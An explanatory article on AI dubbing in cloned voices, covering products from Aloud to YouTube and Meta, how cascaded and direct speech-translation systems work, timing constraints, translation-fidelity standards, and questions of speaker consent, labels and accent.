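# AI dubbing in a cloned voice: faithful translation, speaker consent and how to check both

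## What dubbing in a cloned voice is

AI dubbing replaces recorded speech with machine-made speech in another language. Software recognises what a person said, translates it and speaks the translation. Many systems now do this in a copy of the person's own voice, so listeners hear that voice say words in Portuguese or Hindi, for example, that the person never spoke.

On 5 January 2025 the American podcaster Lex Fridman published a three-hour video interview with Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine. They spoke in a mixture of Ukrainian, Russian and English. YouTube viewers could choose the original audio or a soundtrack entirely in English, Ukrainian or Russian, with English as the default. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Volodymyr Zelenskyy*, Fridman thanked the synthetic-voice company ElevenLabs for helping with the new soundtracks, which it made with "a mix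 of AI and humans". Speech Technology's *ElevenLabs Launches AI Dubbing* describes the company's dubbing tool as keeping the original speaker's voice and speech patterns. On the Ukrainian track, viewers could hear Fridman's questions in Ukrainian, a language he told the audience he does not speak. Kate Tsurkan, in the Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky takes on Putin apologists, US skeptics on 3-hour Lex Fridman podcast*, called the results "awkward".

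Fridman and Zelensky are the source speakers here, the people whose words the dub translates. A voice clone is a model, or a setting of one, that produces new speech resembling a particular person's voice. Unlike a recording, a clone can speak any text that whoever controls it chooses, including sentences nobody has ever said. A dubbing actor voices someone else's role in another language.

AI dubbing does not need a cloned voice. YouTube's early dubs used stock synthetic voices, according to *Explaining auto dubbing* (Rijo, 2026). Listeners have much less reason to mistake a stock voice for the speaker's own.

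### Subtitles, voice-over and studio dubbing

Subtitles keep the original soundtrack, so viewers hear the speaker while reading the translation, and those who know a little of the language can sometimes catch a mismatch. In *Overcoming the language barrier in videos with Aloud*, Kottahachchi and Abeysinghe (2022) argue that subtitles suit phones badly, because the screen is small and the text demands constant attention, and that they are difficult for people with visual or reading impairments. Voice-over, common in television news, lays an interpreter's speech over the original, which stays faintly audible. Studio dubbing replaces the original speech with actors performing a translated script in time with the picture. Kottahachchi and Abeysinghe say traditional dubbing takes weeks of effort and a large budget, too much for most people who post videos online.

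With any of these older methods, the audience can tell that the speech has been translated because the words appear as text or in another person's voice. A cloned voice removes that cue. Lip sync also removes the visible cue by altering the picture so that the mouth fits the new words. In November 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres described watching such a video of himself, made by an app. *Why the AI translation of Javier Milei’s WEF speech continues to dazzle* (Combs, 2024) quotes him on the "surreal experience" of seeing himself give a speech in flawless Chinese, a language he does not speak.

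Human translation is imperfect too. Fridman complained that the live interpreter ran two to three seconds behind and "translated partially and poorly". The American broadcaster CBS hired three independent interpreters for its own interview with Zelensky. One translated live, another translated the whole video verbatim, and the third sat with the editors to verify their cuts. Some English phrases still differed in length from the Ukrainian, and the editors had to fit them as best they could. A fully automatic dub faces the same problem and may reach its audience without any of the three checks.

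### Whose voices are at stake

Source speakers and dubbing actors have different reasons to worry about voice clones. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described both groups' concerns in 2023, soon after Spotify began translating podcasts.

Dubbing in a cloned voice is risky for the speaker because a mistake sounds like their own words, whereas the audience may blame the studio for a dubbing actor's mistake. IAPP points to the added risk that the translated audio travels out of context or that people later presume it to be the original. Viewers of a clip cut from a dub and reposted can't switch to the original track. When YouTube launched its own dubbing service, it warned creators that a translation might be wrong or that the dubbed voice might not accurately represent the speaker.

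Dubbing actors may have their voices copied or lose work. IAPP reports fears among voice actors that platforms will license their recordings to train voice software, that synthetic voices will reduce their already sporadic work, and that strangers will make their voices speak hateful material without their knowledge. When a platform clones an American podcaster's voice for a Spanish track, it doesn't copy a Spanish actor's voice, but it may take a job that a Spanish actor would have had. The podcaster's permission doesn't address that loss. A studio that clones a dubbing actor's voice for a film role needs that actor's agreement, whatever the star on screen has agreed to.

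The amount of work at risk depends on the material. Rijo notes that studio dubbing is priced for film and television, and few makers of a weekly video would have hired an actor. The threat of replacement is therefore most serious in film, television and games. Robert Wahl, a computer scientist at Concordia University Wisconsin, told Combs to expect a net improvement in production jobs after a period of adjustment. That is one academic's forecast about production work in general, so it gives dubbing actors little reassurance about their own jobs.

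### From Aloud to live dubbing

Google's incubator for experimental projects, Area 120, introduced Aloud on 9 March 2022. Creators supplied a video with subtitles or corrected a transcript the software had made, and Aloud returned a free dub in Spanish or Portuguese within minutes. Its founders did not want audiences to confuse a synthetic dub with the original or with the work of voice actors, and they required creators to declare every dub as synthetic. Rijo writes that YouTube began testing the tool with hundreds of creators in June 2023 and promised voices closer to the creator's own.

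Spotify had started earlier, on 25 September 2023, with a trial of podcast translation that used OpenAI's voice-generation technology. It advertised the result as "all in the podcaster's voice". The first Spanish episodes included Fridman's interview with the historian Yuval Noah Harari and an episode of *Armchair Expert* with the actor Kristen Bell. Spotify said it had worked closely with five hosts, including Fridman, but did not mention any agreement with the guests, who are also source speakers. On 10 October 2023, ElevenLabs released AI Dubbing, a tool for more than 20 languages that let people translate speech in a cloned voice without an arrangement with a platform.

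YouTube formally launched AI dubbing on 10 December 2024 for channels in its revenue-sharing programme that focused on knowledge and information. The tool dubbed English into eight languages and those eight into English. A wider release to millions of creators in June 2025 drew heavy criticism for "robotic" voices, according to Slator's *YouTube Rolls Out Multilingual ‘Expressive Speech’ for AI Dubbing*. YouTube responded with Expressive Speech, a feature that carries the pitch, intonation and energy of the original into the dub.

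On 19 August 2025, Meta launched a tool for Facebook and Instagram that uses the "sound and tone of your own voice" and can also adjust the speaker's lip movements (Meta, 2025). It started with English and Spanish and added Hindi and Portuguese in October. By July 2026, Instagram also offered Japanese, Korean, French, German and Italian (Kata, 2026, *Meta Expands AI Voice Translation for Reels to 5 New Languages*).

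YouTube opened its auto-dubbing service to all creators on 4 February 2026, with 27 languages and Expressive Speech in eight of them (YouTube, *Unlocking a global audience with auto dubbing*). *Made On YouTube 2026 Event Unveils Major AI Upgrades* (Qureshi, 2026) reports that YouTube announced real-time dubbing for live broadcasts in September 2026. Speakers cannot listen to the translation in a live dub before the audience does.

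YouTube (2026) says that millions of channels use auto dubbing and that, as of December 2025, more than 6 million viewers a day watched at least ten minutes of dubbed material. That is at least a million hours of viewing a day. According to the company's product lead, Buddhika Kottahachchi, people watch a dubbed version for about 75% as long on average as the original (PPC Land, *YouTube auto dubbing tops 6M daily viewers, expands to 27 languages*, 2026).

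These are the company's own numbers, and Rijo notes that no independent auditor has checked them. They also combine dubs that imitate the speaker with dubs that do not, so the audience for cloned voices must be smaller by some unknown amount. Not every viewer counted prefers a dub, since YouTube turns the feature on by default for eligible creators and picks a soundtrack for the viewer. PPC Land found viewers who complained of getting dubs when they already spoke the original language. Viewing time is an even weaker measure of accuracy, because a viewer who cannot follow the original will rarely notice where the dub departs from it.

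### Faithfulness and agreement

For any dub in a cloned voice, we can ask whether it is faithful, meaning that listeners come away with what the source speaker conveyed, and whether that speaker agreed to it. A dub can meet either condition without meeting the other.

The best-known case that raises the question of the speaker's agreement is an English version of a speech that Javier Milei, the president of Argentina, gave in Spanish at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024. Aaron Slodov, the chief executive of an American manufacturing company, made it with software from HeyGen, a Los Angeles start-up, and posted it on the social network X. Milei's lips moved in near-perfect time with the English. In the post, which appears in The Daily Declaration's *Argentina's President Javier Milei Takes a Torch to the Davos Elite* (2024), Slodov called the clip better than the "dubbed version".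 According to Combs, the clip reached 75 million views.

Combs does not report that anyone asked Milei. HeyGen's *Video Translation*, a page of customer stories, instead presents Milei as the user of the tool, translating the speech in real time into several languages. That is hard to reconcile with Combs's account, in which an American businessman made and posted the English clip. Combs seems more reliable on who made it, since HeyGen had a product to sell, but his account does not settle whether Milei's office gave permission. If nobody asked and every English sentence was accurate, the clip would be faithful, but Milei would have had no say in a performance that millions of people heard as his.

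An invented example shows the reverse. A pharmacist in Ohio films a short video in English about a painkiller, turns on Meta's translation tool and skips the optional review. The pharmacist says "no more than fifteen milligrams" while a delivery van idles outside. The software transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", and viewers in Mexico hear *cincuenta miligramos* in the pharmacist's voice. The pharmacist chose the tool, the language and the use of the voice, but the dub still gives a dangerous dose. YouTube's help page for creators, *Use automatic dubbing*, includes background noise among the known sources of trouble, along with accents, idioms and proper nouns.

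A signed form or a ticked box would look the same whether the dub said fifteen or fifty, so only someone who compared the two soundtracks would find the mistake. A bad enough error could arguably undo the pharmacist's consent too, because agreeing to a translation hardly covers making the pharmacist appear to say something else.

Consent to dubbing can also depend on the language. When Fridman pressed for a conversation in Russian, Zelensky, who speaks it fluently, replied that he could not use it for the whole interview while Russian missiles and drones were killing Ukrainians, and asked to speak Ukrainian. He did use some Russian, and he told Fridman that each of them could speak as he liked. The published Russian soundtrack nonetheless presents the entire interview in Russian. In his introduction to the episode, Fridman does not mention whether Zelensky approved that track. A speaker in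 Zelensky's position could welcome the interview, accept a clone of his voice for the English version and find no fault with the translation, but still object to hearing himself in Russian.

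## How the translated voice track is made

Most AI dubbing tools are cascaded systems, in which one program recognises the speech, another translates it and a third speaks the translation. *From Speech-to-Speech Translation to Automatic Dubbing* (Federico, Enyedi and colleagues at Amazon, 2020) added steps that fit the new speech to the timing of the video and the sound of the room. Rijo writes that commercial products still follow the same sequence.

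### One sentence through a cascaded system

Suppose the pharmacist from Ohio says, "Take no more than fifteen milligrams a day." The sentence lasts 2.4 seconds. The delivery van is still idling outside, but this time the software transcribes the number correctly.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | The original soundtrack | The pharmacist's speech on one track, the van on another |
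| Recognition | The speech | The English sentence as text, with the time of each word |
| Translation | The English text and a target length | *No tome más de quince miligramos al día* |
| Time alignment | The Spanish text and the timing of the English phrases and pauses | Spanish phrases, each with a time slot |
| Synthesis | The Spanish phrases, their slots and a sample of the pharmacist's voice | Spanish speech in a copy of that voice |
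| Mixing | The Spanish speech and the background track | The finished soundtrack |
| Lip alteration (optional) | The finished soundtrack and the original picture | A picture in which the mouth fits the Spanish |

To separate speech from background sound, Federico and colleagues trained a neural network on mixtures they made from 360 hours of clean speech and 120 hours of other sounds. Because they had the original recordings behind each mixture, they could measure the network's error. The network works on a spectrogram, a grid of numbers showing a sound's energy at each frequency over time. Overlapping voices are harder to handle. According to Rijo, Meta's tool accepts at most two speakers, who must not talk over each other.

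An error in recognition is hard to undo because the translation program receives only text. If "fifteen" is transcribed as "fifty", the program has no recording to check against. The transcript also omits emphasis, so "no more" looks the same whether the pharmacist stresses it or mumbles it. *Listening or Reading?* (2025) lists the loss of emphasis and of meaningful pauses among the main limitations of cascaded translation. On YouTube, recognition also depends on the language the creator has set for the video, and a wrong setting leads to a mistranslated dub.

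Federico and colleagues used tags to control the length of translations. They sorted 150 million English-Italian sentence pairs into short, normal and long by the length of the Italian relative to the English, and put the matching tag in front of each English sentence during training. Afterwards, adding the "short" tag to a new sentence made a compact translation more likely. On their test material, the Italian averaged 97% of the English length.

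The alignment program then places the pauses in the translation. If the pharmacist stops for breath after "milligrams", the Spanish needs a break too, where a Spanish speaker might pause. For each possible break, the program multiplies a score for how well the original and translated phrases match in length by a score for how natural a pause would be there. It keeps the set of breaks with the best overall score.

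To synthesize the speech, one network turns the text into a spectrogram and a second, called a vocoder, turns that into sound. Federico and colleagues stretched or squeezed the spectrogram to fit the time available before passing it to the vocoder. They found that this sounded better than stretching the finished audio.

When mixing the audio, their system estimates how long sound takes to die away in the original room, adds a matching echo to the new voice and restores the background sound. In a test on 24 clips from TED Talks, 14 volunteers rated naturalness from 0 to 100. The nine who were not Italian rated the clips about ten points higher with the echo and background added. The five Italians rated them only one point higher, a difference that could be chance. Their comments suggest that awkward pacing in the speech bothered them more.

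Some systems also alter the speaker's lips in the video. *Improving Video Voice Dubbing Through Deep Learning* (McCartney, Kwatra and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google prototype that learns from existing videos of a speaker how that person's mouth moves with different sounds. It generates a mouth to match the new audio, then blends it into the original footage with the right head position and lighting. Studios otherwise adapt the dialogue to the visible lips, which can make the translation slightly less accurate, according to McCartney and colleagues. Altering the lips reduces the need to do this.

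### Giving a voice another language

Federico and colleagues used two stock Italian voices. For a cloned voice, developers have two main ways to make the synthetic speech sound like a particular person.

McCartney and colleagues took a speech model that covered several languages and retrained parts of it on recordings of the speaker, mixed with some of the original multilingual data. This produces a separate model for each person. Many newer systems skip the retraining and take a short clip of the voice as an extra input each time they generate speech. They don't need a separate model for each voice, so anyone with access to the system and a suitable clip can create a clone.

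The clip first becomes a spectrogram. In some systems, a network called a speaker encoder condenses this grid into a fixed-length list of numbers. Two clips of the same person should give similar lists even if the words differ, because the list is meant to capture the qualities of the voice, not the words. The synthesis program uses the list and the text to produce speech with those qualities.

*X-Voice* (Xu, Liu et al., 2026) uses the whole spectrogram of the clip instead. Its model learned to fill gaps in recordings with speech that matched both the text and the surrounding voice. To make a dub, the model receives the pharmacist's clip followed by a blank stretch, along with the Spanish text. It fills the blank with random noise and turns the noise into speech over 16 small steps, guided by the clip and the text. The length of the blank sets the length of the speech, which is convenient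 for dubbing.

The pharmacist's clip contains no Spanish, so the Spanish pronunciation must come from other people. X-Voice learned from 420,000 hours of speech in 30 languages. Xu and colleagues converted most of the text into the International Phonetic Alphabet, which has one set of symbols for the sounds of all languages. The model can therefore learn how to pronounce a symbol from thousands of speakers and apply that pronunciation to the voice of someone who has never made the sound. If the pharmacist doesn't speak Spanish, the dub is a plausible guess at how they would sound, because there is no real recording to compare it with.

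An English accent can leak into the Spanish because the clip carries the speaker's accent along with their voice. Xu and colleagues reduced the leakage by labelling the target language both in the text and at every step of generation. When the model generated Chinese speech from an English clip, a speech recognition program got 6.05% of the words wrong with only the text labelled, about the same as with no label. Labelling the generation steps too reduced the errors to 1.87%. The error rate measures how intelligible the speech is to a machine, so it reflects accent only indirectly.

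Making pronunciation clearer can make the voice sound less like the speaker. X-Voice has a control for how strongly the clip and the text together guide the output. Turning it up from 2.5 to 4.0 reduced word errors from 8.85% to 8.62%, but also lowered speaker similarity from 0.693 to 0.672. Xu and colleagues reached 8.20% and 0.685 by using separate controls for voice and pronunciation and adjusting them during generation. In their listening tests, the version of X-Voice that needs no transcript of the clip tended to score slightly lower for likeness. They suggest that it smooths out a speaker's accented or unusual pronunciation. A person with a strong regional accent could therefore be dubbed into Spanish with standard pronunciation, in a voice that friends find slightly wrong.

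### Translating speech directly

Direct speech-to-speech translation uses a single model to turn speech in one language into speech in another. Google Research's *Introducing Translatotron* presented the first such model in 2019, including a version that kept the speaker's voice. Its translations were worse than those of a conventional cascade, as NDTV's *Google Pixel 3a Could Be a Game Changer* reported at the time. *Translatotron 2* (Jia, Ramanovich and colleagues, 2022) came close to cascade quality. *Real-time speech-to-speech translation* (Misiunas and Ablavatski, 2025) describes a Google system that translates in the speaker's own voice with a delay of about two seconds. The system was already running in Google Meet and on Pixel 10 phones, according to Slator's *Google Reveals ‘Secret Sauce’ Behind Its AI Live Speech Translation*.

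A direct model can use the original sound when it generates the new speech, so it can carry over tone that a transcript loses. *STEB* (Cheng, Bian and colleagues, 2026) compared two cascades with four direct systems on 32.6 hours of Chinese and English drama, interviews, advertising and other material. The cascades scored 1.67 to 1.73 out of 5 for preserving emotion, and the direct systems scored 3.10 to 3.82. Giving the cascades written instructions about the emotion made almost no difference.

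An AI judge gave those scores, and its rankings agreed only moderately with human listeners' rankings. But the listeners didn't agree with one another much better, and the gap between the two kinds of system is wide. The cascades translated better, according to the scores, and kept more laughter and audible breaths because they wrote them into the text as markers, though even the best cascade scored only 2.31 out of 5 for keeping these sounds.

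*Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models* (Koudounas, Futami and colleagues, 2026) found no overall winner among 1,248 combinations of system and language. Cascades kept the speaker's voice and timing better, direct models sounded more natural, and translation quality differed by only a few points. Most of the test recordings were of people reading sentences aloud, so they contained little emotion for a direct model to preserve.

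For a reviewer, the main drawback of direct translation is that there may be no text between the two recordings. To check the Spanish, the reviewer must then listen to all of it or have software transcribe it, which may introduce new errors. In practice, many of these models do produce text. *Kraken* (Futami, Shahmohammadi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that produces a transcript, then a translation and then speech, with access to the original audio throughout. The four direct models that Koudounas and colleagues tested also produce text alongside the speech.

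The written translation can differ from what listeners hear. Cheng and colleagues scored both the written translation and the finished speech. From English to Chinese, the better cascade scored 61.5 out of 100 for text and 59.7 for speech, while Seed LiveInterpret 2.0, a commercial direct system, scored 48.0 and 41.7. The program that transcribed the speech for scoring probably caused some of the loss. Even so, checking the text alone is not enough to approve the dub.

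### Fitting the words into the time

Isochrony means matching the timing of dubbed speech and its pauses to the original. Suppose the pharmacist's cloned voice needs 3.1 seconds to say *No tome más de quince miligramos al día* at normal speed, but the English sentence lasts only 2.4 seconds. To fit, the voice must speak about 29% faster (3.1 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 1.29), or the translation must be 0.7 seconds shorter at normal speed, a cut of about 23%.

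In *Machine Translation Verbosity Control for Automatic Dubbing*, Lakew, Federico and colleagues (2021) aimed for translations within 10% of the original length, because synthetic speech can stretch a little without anyone noticing. Speaking the Spanish sentence 10% faster would shorten it to 2.8 seconds, which is still too long. Their limit would not catch this problem because they measured length in characters, and the Spanish sentence has 40 characters while the English has 43.

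A shortened translation has to keep the meaning of the original. Leaving out *al día* cuts the sentence from fourteen syllables to eleven, which take about 2.4 seconds at the same pace, but it also removes the daily limit. *Máximo quince miligramos diarios*, "maximum fifteen milligrams daily", also has eleven syllables and keeps the limit. A program that measures only length would rate the two versions equally.

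Speeding up the speech can also make a dub worse. The five Italians in Amazon's test rated dubs with shortened translations and aligned pauses about 11 points lower than plain dubs, which had scored around 47. They complained that the speech was too fast, too slow or uneven. Five people are too few to settle how much timing should count. YouTube won't dub a video whose speech is so fast that the result would be "unlistenable, sped-up".

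The other possibility is to let the dub run over.

### How human dubbers make the trade

In *Dubbing in Practice*, Brannon, Virkar and Thompson (2022) studied which of these compromises professionals choose. They collected 319.57 hours of video from 54 Amazon Studios titles, all available at the end of 2021, before cloned-voice dubbing became widely available. Their main comparisons use the about 36 hours in which they could match English lines to both German and Spanish dubs by human actors.

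Each line's score is the time when both the original actor and the dubbing actor were speaking, divided by the time when either was. A perfect match scores 1. The average was 0.658 and the median 0.731. If the pharmacist's Spanish started on time and ran on at its normal pace, it would overlap with the original for 2.4 of 3.1 seconds, a score of 0.77, which is above both figures. So a program that squeezes the sentence into its slot enforces a rule that professionals often break. The professionals matched the timing only slightly better when the speaker's mouth was visible, averaging 0.684 against 0.662 when it was not. Lip movements matched even less, with the original and the dub calling for the same mouth shape during only about 12% of on-screen speech.

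The dubbing actors did not seem to rush or drag their lines to make them fit. Doing so would have made their speaking rate vary more, but it varied less than that of the original actors, with a standard deviation of 1.25 words per second in Spanish against 1.47 in the matching English. The German figures were similar. The comparison is rough because words differ in length between languages.

Brannon and colleagues also did not find that dubbers gave up accuracy. If dubbers did, translations should be worse when the speaker's mouth is visible, because timing matters most then, but two automatic measures of translation quality showed no meaningful difference. This test is indirect because it would miss any loss that affected all lines equally. Also, fewer than a tenth of the matched lines were labeled for whether the mouth was in view. The evidence on timing and speaking rate is stronger.

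Character counts were a poor guide to timing in these dubs. About 70% of the lines differed in length from the English by more than 10%, and the size of the difference did little to predict how well the speech overlapped. Brannon and colleagues therefore recommend that automatic systems work on timing directly.

They also found that dubbing actors echo the original performance. When a line was higher in pitch or faster in English, the dub tended to be as well, and there was a weak link even between individual words with the same meaning. A cascade that passes on only a transcript cannot do this.

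### Choosing words by how they will sound

In an ordinary cascade, the translator finishes before anyone knows how well the speech will fit. *X-Dubbing* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) connects translation with speech generation and leaves the picture unchanged. Its system has two programs, the Dubbing Translator and the Voice Actor.

The Dubbing Translator takes the original audio and the start and end times of each stretch of speech, and writes a script with pause markers. Choi and colleagues had no large collection of real dubs to train it on, so they used 14.9 hours of French talks with ordinary English translations. To place the pauses, they estimated how long each translation would take to say from its syllable count and the usual speaking rates of the two languages.

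The Voice Actor is a modified version of X-Voice. It receives the script and a sample of the speaker's voice, plus a plan that marks every moment as speech or silence and data about the speaker's mouth movements. It learned to use the last two from about 200 hours of English video.

Choi and colleagues then had the Dubbing Translator write several versions of each sentence and the Voice Actor speak them. They threw out versions with the wrong number of pauses and scored the rest for pace, estimated translation quality and lip match. They then paired versions where one was at least as good as the other on every score and better on at least one. They trained the Dubbing Translator further on 7,752 of these pairs, so that it would favour wording that fits when spoken. A reviewer can still read the script before the Voice Actor speaks it.

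Pause overlap, the time when both tracks pause divided by the time when either does, was 0.551 for the system and 0.129 for a plain cascade built from the same underlying models. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.658 for human dubbers, which measures overlapping speech. The translation scores were nearly the same, at 42.34 out of 100 for the system and 41.93 for the cascade. Translating each stretch between pauses separately raised pause overlap slightly, to 0.578, but lowered the translation score to 38.61.

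Most of the timing improvement seems to come from controlling the synthesis. Without the later training on preferred wording, pause overlap was already 0.563, and it fell to 0.366 when Choi and colleagues removed the pause information from the Voice Actor. Adding the later training slightly reduced the overlap but raised the translation score from 41.55 to 42.34.

The listening test had only 15 raters and 12 clips. On a five-point scale, raters gave X-Dubbing 4.01 for how well the speech fitted the picture and 3.99 for naturalness, against 3.13 and 3.54 for the plain cascade. All the tests used French-to-English translation and one visible speaker giving a talk, so they provide little evidence about conversations or other languages. The raters did not judge whether the translation was correct. The automatic translation score compares the wording with a reference translation, so a dub that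 changed fifteen milligrams to fifty would score only slightly lower.

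## What counts as a faithful rendering

Changing fifteen milligrams to fifty is a mistake by any standard. Other choices are harder to judge because translators disagree about what a translation should preserve.

### Competing standards

The simplest standard is that a translation must make the same claims about the world as the original, though its wording and grammar may differ. In 1964 the American linguist Eugene Nida described another standard, dynamic equivalence, under which a translation should affect its readers much as the original affected its own. In 1984 Katharina Reiss and Hans Vermeer set out skopos theory, named after the Greek word for purpose. They held that the right translation depends on what it is for, so one text can have several good translations.

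Kayano and Sugawara (2025), in *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment*, note that equivalence with the source text has become less influential among translation scholars since the late 1970s but still shapes the scores that developers use to test translation software. Professional translators usually work to a specification agreed with the client. Kayano and Sugawara consider purpose, audience and style essential to any specification, while requirements such as terminology and length depend on the project.

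A dub can serve its agreed purpose even when that purpose is bad. For example, a campaign could order a Spanish dub that makes its candidate sound more moderate than in English. Christiane Nord added a duty of loyalty to skopos theory for this reason. Translators may adapt a text to a new purpose, but they may not contradict what its author meant.

The choice of standard affects which software looks best. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) used reviewers' error counts to compare pairs of translation systems on accuracy of meaning and on fluency. The two rankings differed for 26% to 33% of pairs, depending on the test set.

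American court interpreters have much less freedom than other translators. Nevada Courts' *Code of Professional Responsibility Commentary* (2025) requires them to convey everything a witness says, without additions, omissions or explanations, even if it is rambling, obscene or apparently mistaken. They should not translate word for word where that would distort the meaning. They also speak as the witness. In an example from guidance by NLADA, an American association of legal aid lawyers and public defenders, the interpreter says "I never signed a contract", not "he never signed a contract". Nevada's interpreters must make it clear when they are speaking for themselves, for example to ask for a repetition.

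Three invented lines show how far apart these standards can be.

| Original | Same propositions | Same effect | Agreed purpose | In court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lecturer, in English: "A bicycle can't stand up by itself because it's two-tired" | In Spanish, "because it has two tyres" | A Spanish joke: "What does a bee do at the gym? *Zumba*" | For a physics lesson, a plain sentence about balance | The plain meaning and, if the judge allows it, a note that the English has a pun |
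| A man in Mexico, in Spanish: *Te voy a romper la madre* | "I'm going to beat you up" | "I'm going to kick your ass" | For early-evening news, "I'm going to beat you up" | "I'm going to kick your ass" |
| A manager in Japan, declining an offer: *Sore wa chotto muzukashii desu* | "That's a little difficult" | "I'm afraid we can't" | For a buyer who needs an answer, "No, we can't accept" | "That's a little difficult" |

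The bee joke works in Spanish because *zumba* means "buzzes" and is also the name of the dance workout. It should get the laugh the lecturer wanted, but in a cloned voice it sounds as if the lecturer told a joke about bees, which they never did.

A word-for-word translation of the Mexican threat would be "I'm going to break your mother", which threatens the wrong person. Indiana Courts require the most accurate word even if it is vulgar, so an interpreter there should keep the crudeness. A news editor who tones it down makes the man sound calmer than he was.

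The refusal shows that people can disagree even about what counts as "the same propositions". Many Japanese listeners would understand "a little difficult" as a no, whereas an American buyer might hear an invitation to improve the offer. "I'm afraid we can't" is accurate if the manager's implied answer counts as part of what they said, but it goes too far if only the literal statement counts. An interpreter can keep the literal words and ask the court's permission to explain them, but there is no chance to do this in a finished dub.

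### Why a cloned voice may raise the standard

When a translation is spoken in a stranger's voice, listeners can tell that the words are not the speaker's own. A translation in the speaker's cloned voice lacks that cue and resembles a direct quotation, which people expect to be more faithful than a paraphrase.

In *Quotations as Demonstrations* (1990), the psychologists Herbert Clark and Richard Gerrig argued that a person who quotes someone shows what was said instead of describing it. In the same way, you can show a friend how a man limps by getting up and limping, instead of saying that he drags his left foot. A demonstration never copies everything. If a woman repeats her grandfather's complaint in a growl, her friends take the growl as his but don't assume that he shares her accent. They have to work out which features belong to him and which to her.

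When an actor dubs a speaker, a faithful rendering is easy because the audience credits the speaker with only the rough meaning. With a cloned voice, the voice and manner also seem to be the speaker's, so listeners have less reason to attribute a swear word or an awkward joke to a translator. If they attribute more of what they hear to the speaker, whoever makes the dub has more to get right.

The argument supports the rule that any feature listeners will attribute to the speaker should have a basis in the original. It doesn't require a word-for-word dub. Clark and Gerrig denied that quoting someone commits you to an exact copy, and a sentence in another language couldn't be one anyway.

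Newspapers have long faced a similar problem when they translate quotations. *Translingual quoting in journalism* (Haapanen and Perrin, 2019) says that quotation marks lead readers to expect a fairly exact reproduction, at least of the meaning. Translated quotations often fall short of that. The paper describes a study in which Matsushita compared 150 quotations from Barack Obama in six Japanese newspapers with his original speeches. Omissions made up 53% of the differences, substitutions 31% and additions 10%. The journalists she interviewed thought Obama's staff were unlikely to check the Japanese, and worried more that readers would complain about difficult wording.

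It is fair to hold cloned dubs to a higher standard than newspapers that take these liberties, because journalists can put explanations outside the quotation. A sub-editor at the Finnish edition of *Reader's Digest* considered it wrong to explain, inside a quotation, where the speaker's "here" was. A journalist can name the place in the surrounding sentence, or drop the quotation marks and paraphrase. In a dub, any explanation is heard in the speaker's voice unless someone adds a caption or a narrator.

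A translation can also be inaccurate when a stranger voices it. Darwish and Orero studied an example of voice-over in television news, including the BBC's, and found distortions that made the broadcasts "sexed up copies of the original". Voice-over at least leaves some of the original audible. In *Not just dubbing*, Wincott and Preger (2024) trace some of radio and podcast producers' translation choices to a wish for direct access to reality, which they call "the illusion of non-mediation". A convincing voice clone makes that illusion much easier to create.

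### Whether a label is enough

One reply is that viewers who read a clear label such as "translated by AI" know that the speaker did not choose the Spanish words. Some viewers don't need the label because they know which languages the speaker speaks. Viewers may also recognize a poor clone, as some participants did in the experiments in *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), though this will happen less often as clones improve.

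Listener studies provide only indirect evidence. In *Same Voice, Different Language*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed a two-and-a-half-minute meeting to 45 people who understood both Chinese and English. Each person watched the original English and three Chinese versions with the same wording. One version used a gender-neutral synthetic voice for both speakers, another used stock male and female voices, and the third used clones of the speakers' own voices. Participants rated how credible and likable the speakers seemed on a seven-point scale. The clones averaged about 5.7 and the stock voices about 4.9.

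Listeners therefore seem to find the same translation more credible in the speaker's cloned voice, and they would presumably find a mistranslation more credible too. But the cloned and stock voices were made with different software, so better synthesis may explain some of the difference. Ma and colleagues also did not test whether listeners thought the wording was the speakers' own.

A label may do little to make people more cautious about a natural-sounding voice. *Anonymization of Voices in Spaces for Civic Dialogue* (2024) compared listeners who knew that a storyteller's voice might be altered with listeners who did not. Some heard the original voice, some a version converted to disguise the speaker, and some a synthetic voice. For the converted voice, knowing about the possible alteration made a significant difference on only 2 of 20 questions. For the synthetic voice, it raised the scores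 for trust, respect and authenticity. However, the alteration was meant to protect the storyteller's identity, and it gave listeners no particular reason to doubt the words.

A better test would use a dub containing an insult that the speaker never uttered. Some people would hear it in a cloned voice and others in a stranger's voice, with or without a label, and all would say who they thought chose the insult. Without such a test, it is uncertain how much a cloned voice changes what listeners attribute to the speaker. Whatever the result, a label that gives only a general notice of translation does not identify the words that the software added, softened or guessed, so a viewer who hears the insult still can't tell whether the speaker meant it.

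### Voice, accent, emotion and register

Voices help listeners follow who is speaking. In *Spatial Audio Rendering for Real-Time Speech Translation in Virtual Meetings* (2025), people found it harder to match lines to speakers when the voices were the same gender or sounded alike. A dub that makes two podcast guests sound alike could lead listeners to attribute one guest's opinions to the other, even if every sentence is translated correctly. Likeness scores that compare each clone only with its original might not detect this.

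Accent is harder to render faithfully. If the pharmacist from Ohio speaks no Spanish, a native accent and an American accent are both invented. Zelensky does speak some English, so a dub in flawless English misrepresents how well he speaks it. A Spanish dub could make a farmer from rural Scotland sound like a newsreader from Madrid, which hides where they come from, or like a farmer from Andalusia, which suggests they come from somewhere they have never lived.

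Developers often treat a foreign accent as a defect. In the listening studies for *HeyGen Voice* (2026), a voice-cloning system, participants judged which voice sounded "more native in pronunciation, rhythm, and stress" and chose one for a whole educational lesson. The system takes cues about delivery from a picture, and the studies used one of the speaker in a podcast studio to steer it towards a professional narrator's delivery. A native accent and a narrator's delivery are sensible aims for a lesson, but they could make a nervous eyewitness sound like a presenter.

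Viewers notice accents. In *Generative AI for Video Translation*, Wahid, Han and colleagues compared marketing videos translated by HeyGen with videos in which a person spoke the target language. They showed Indonesian videos to 140 people and English ones to 161. Both groups rated the AI versions as less natural and much less native in accent, but were about as willing to like, share or comment on them as on the human versions. The study used only one video per condition, with different men in the human and AI versions, so some of the difference may come from the speakers.

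A natural-sounding clone may still have lost the speaker's accent. In *It's not a representation of me* (2025), crowdworkers compared recordings in several accents with clones from two commercial services, without knowing which were which. They didn't consistently rate either as more natural, but naturalness ratings don't measure whether people with those accents would recognise themselves in the clones.

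Removing an accent misrepresents the speaker when it leads listeners to a false conclusion that matters. This rarely happens in a chemistry lesson, but the accent may be part of the evidence in a documentary about migration or a speech by a politician who claims to come from a particular region.

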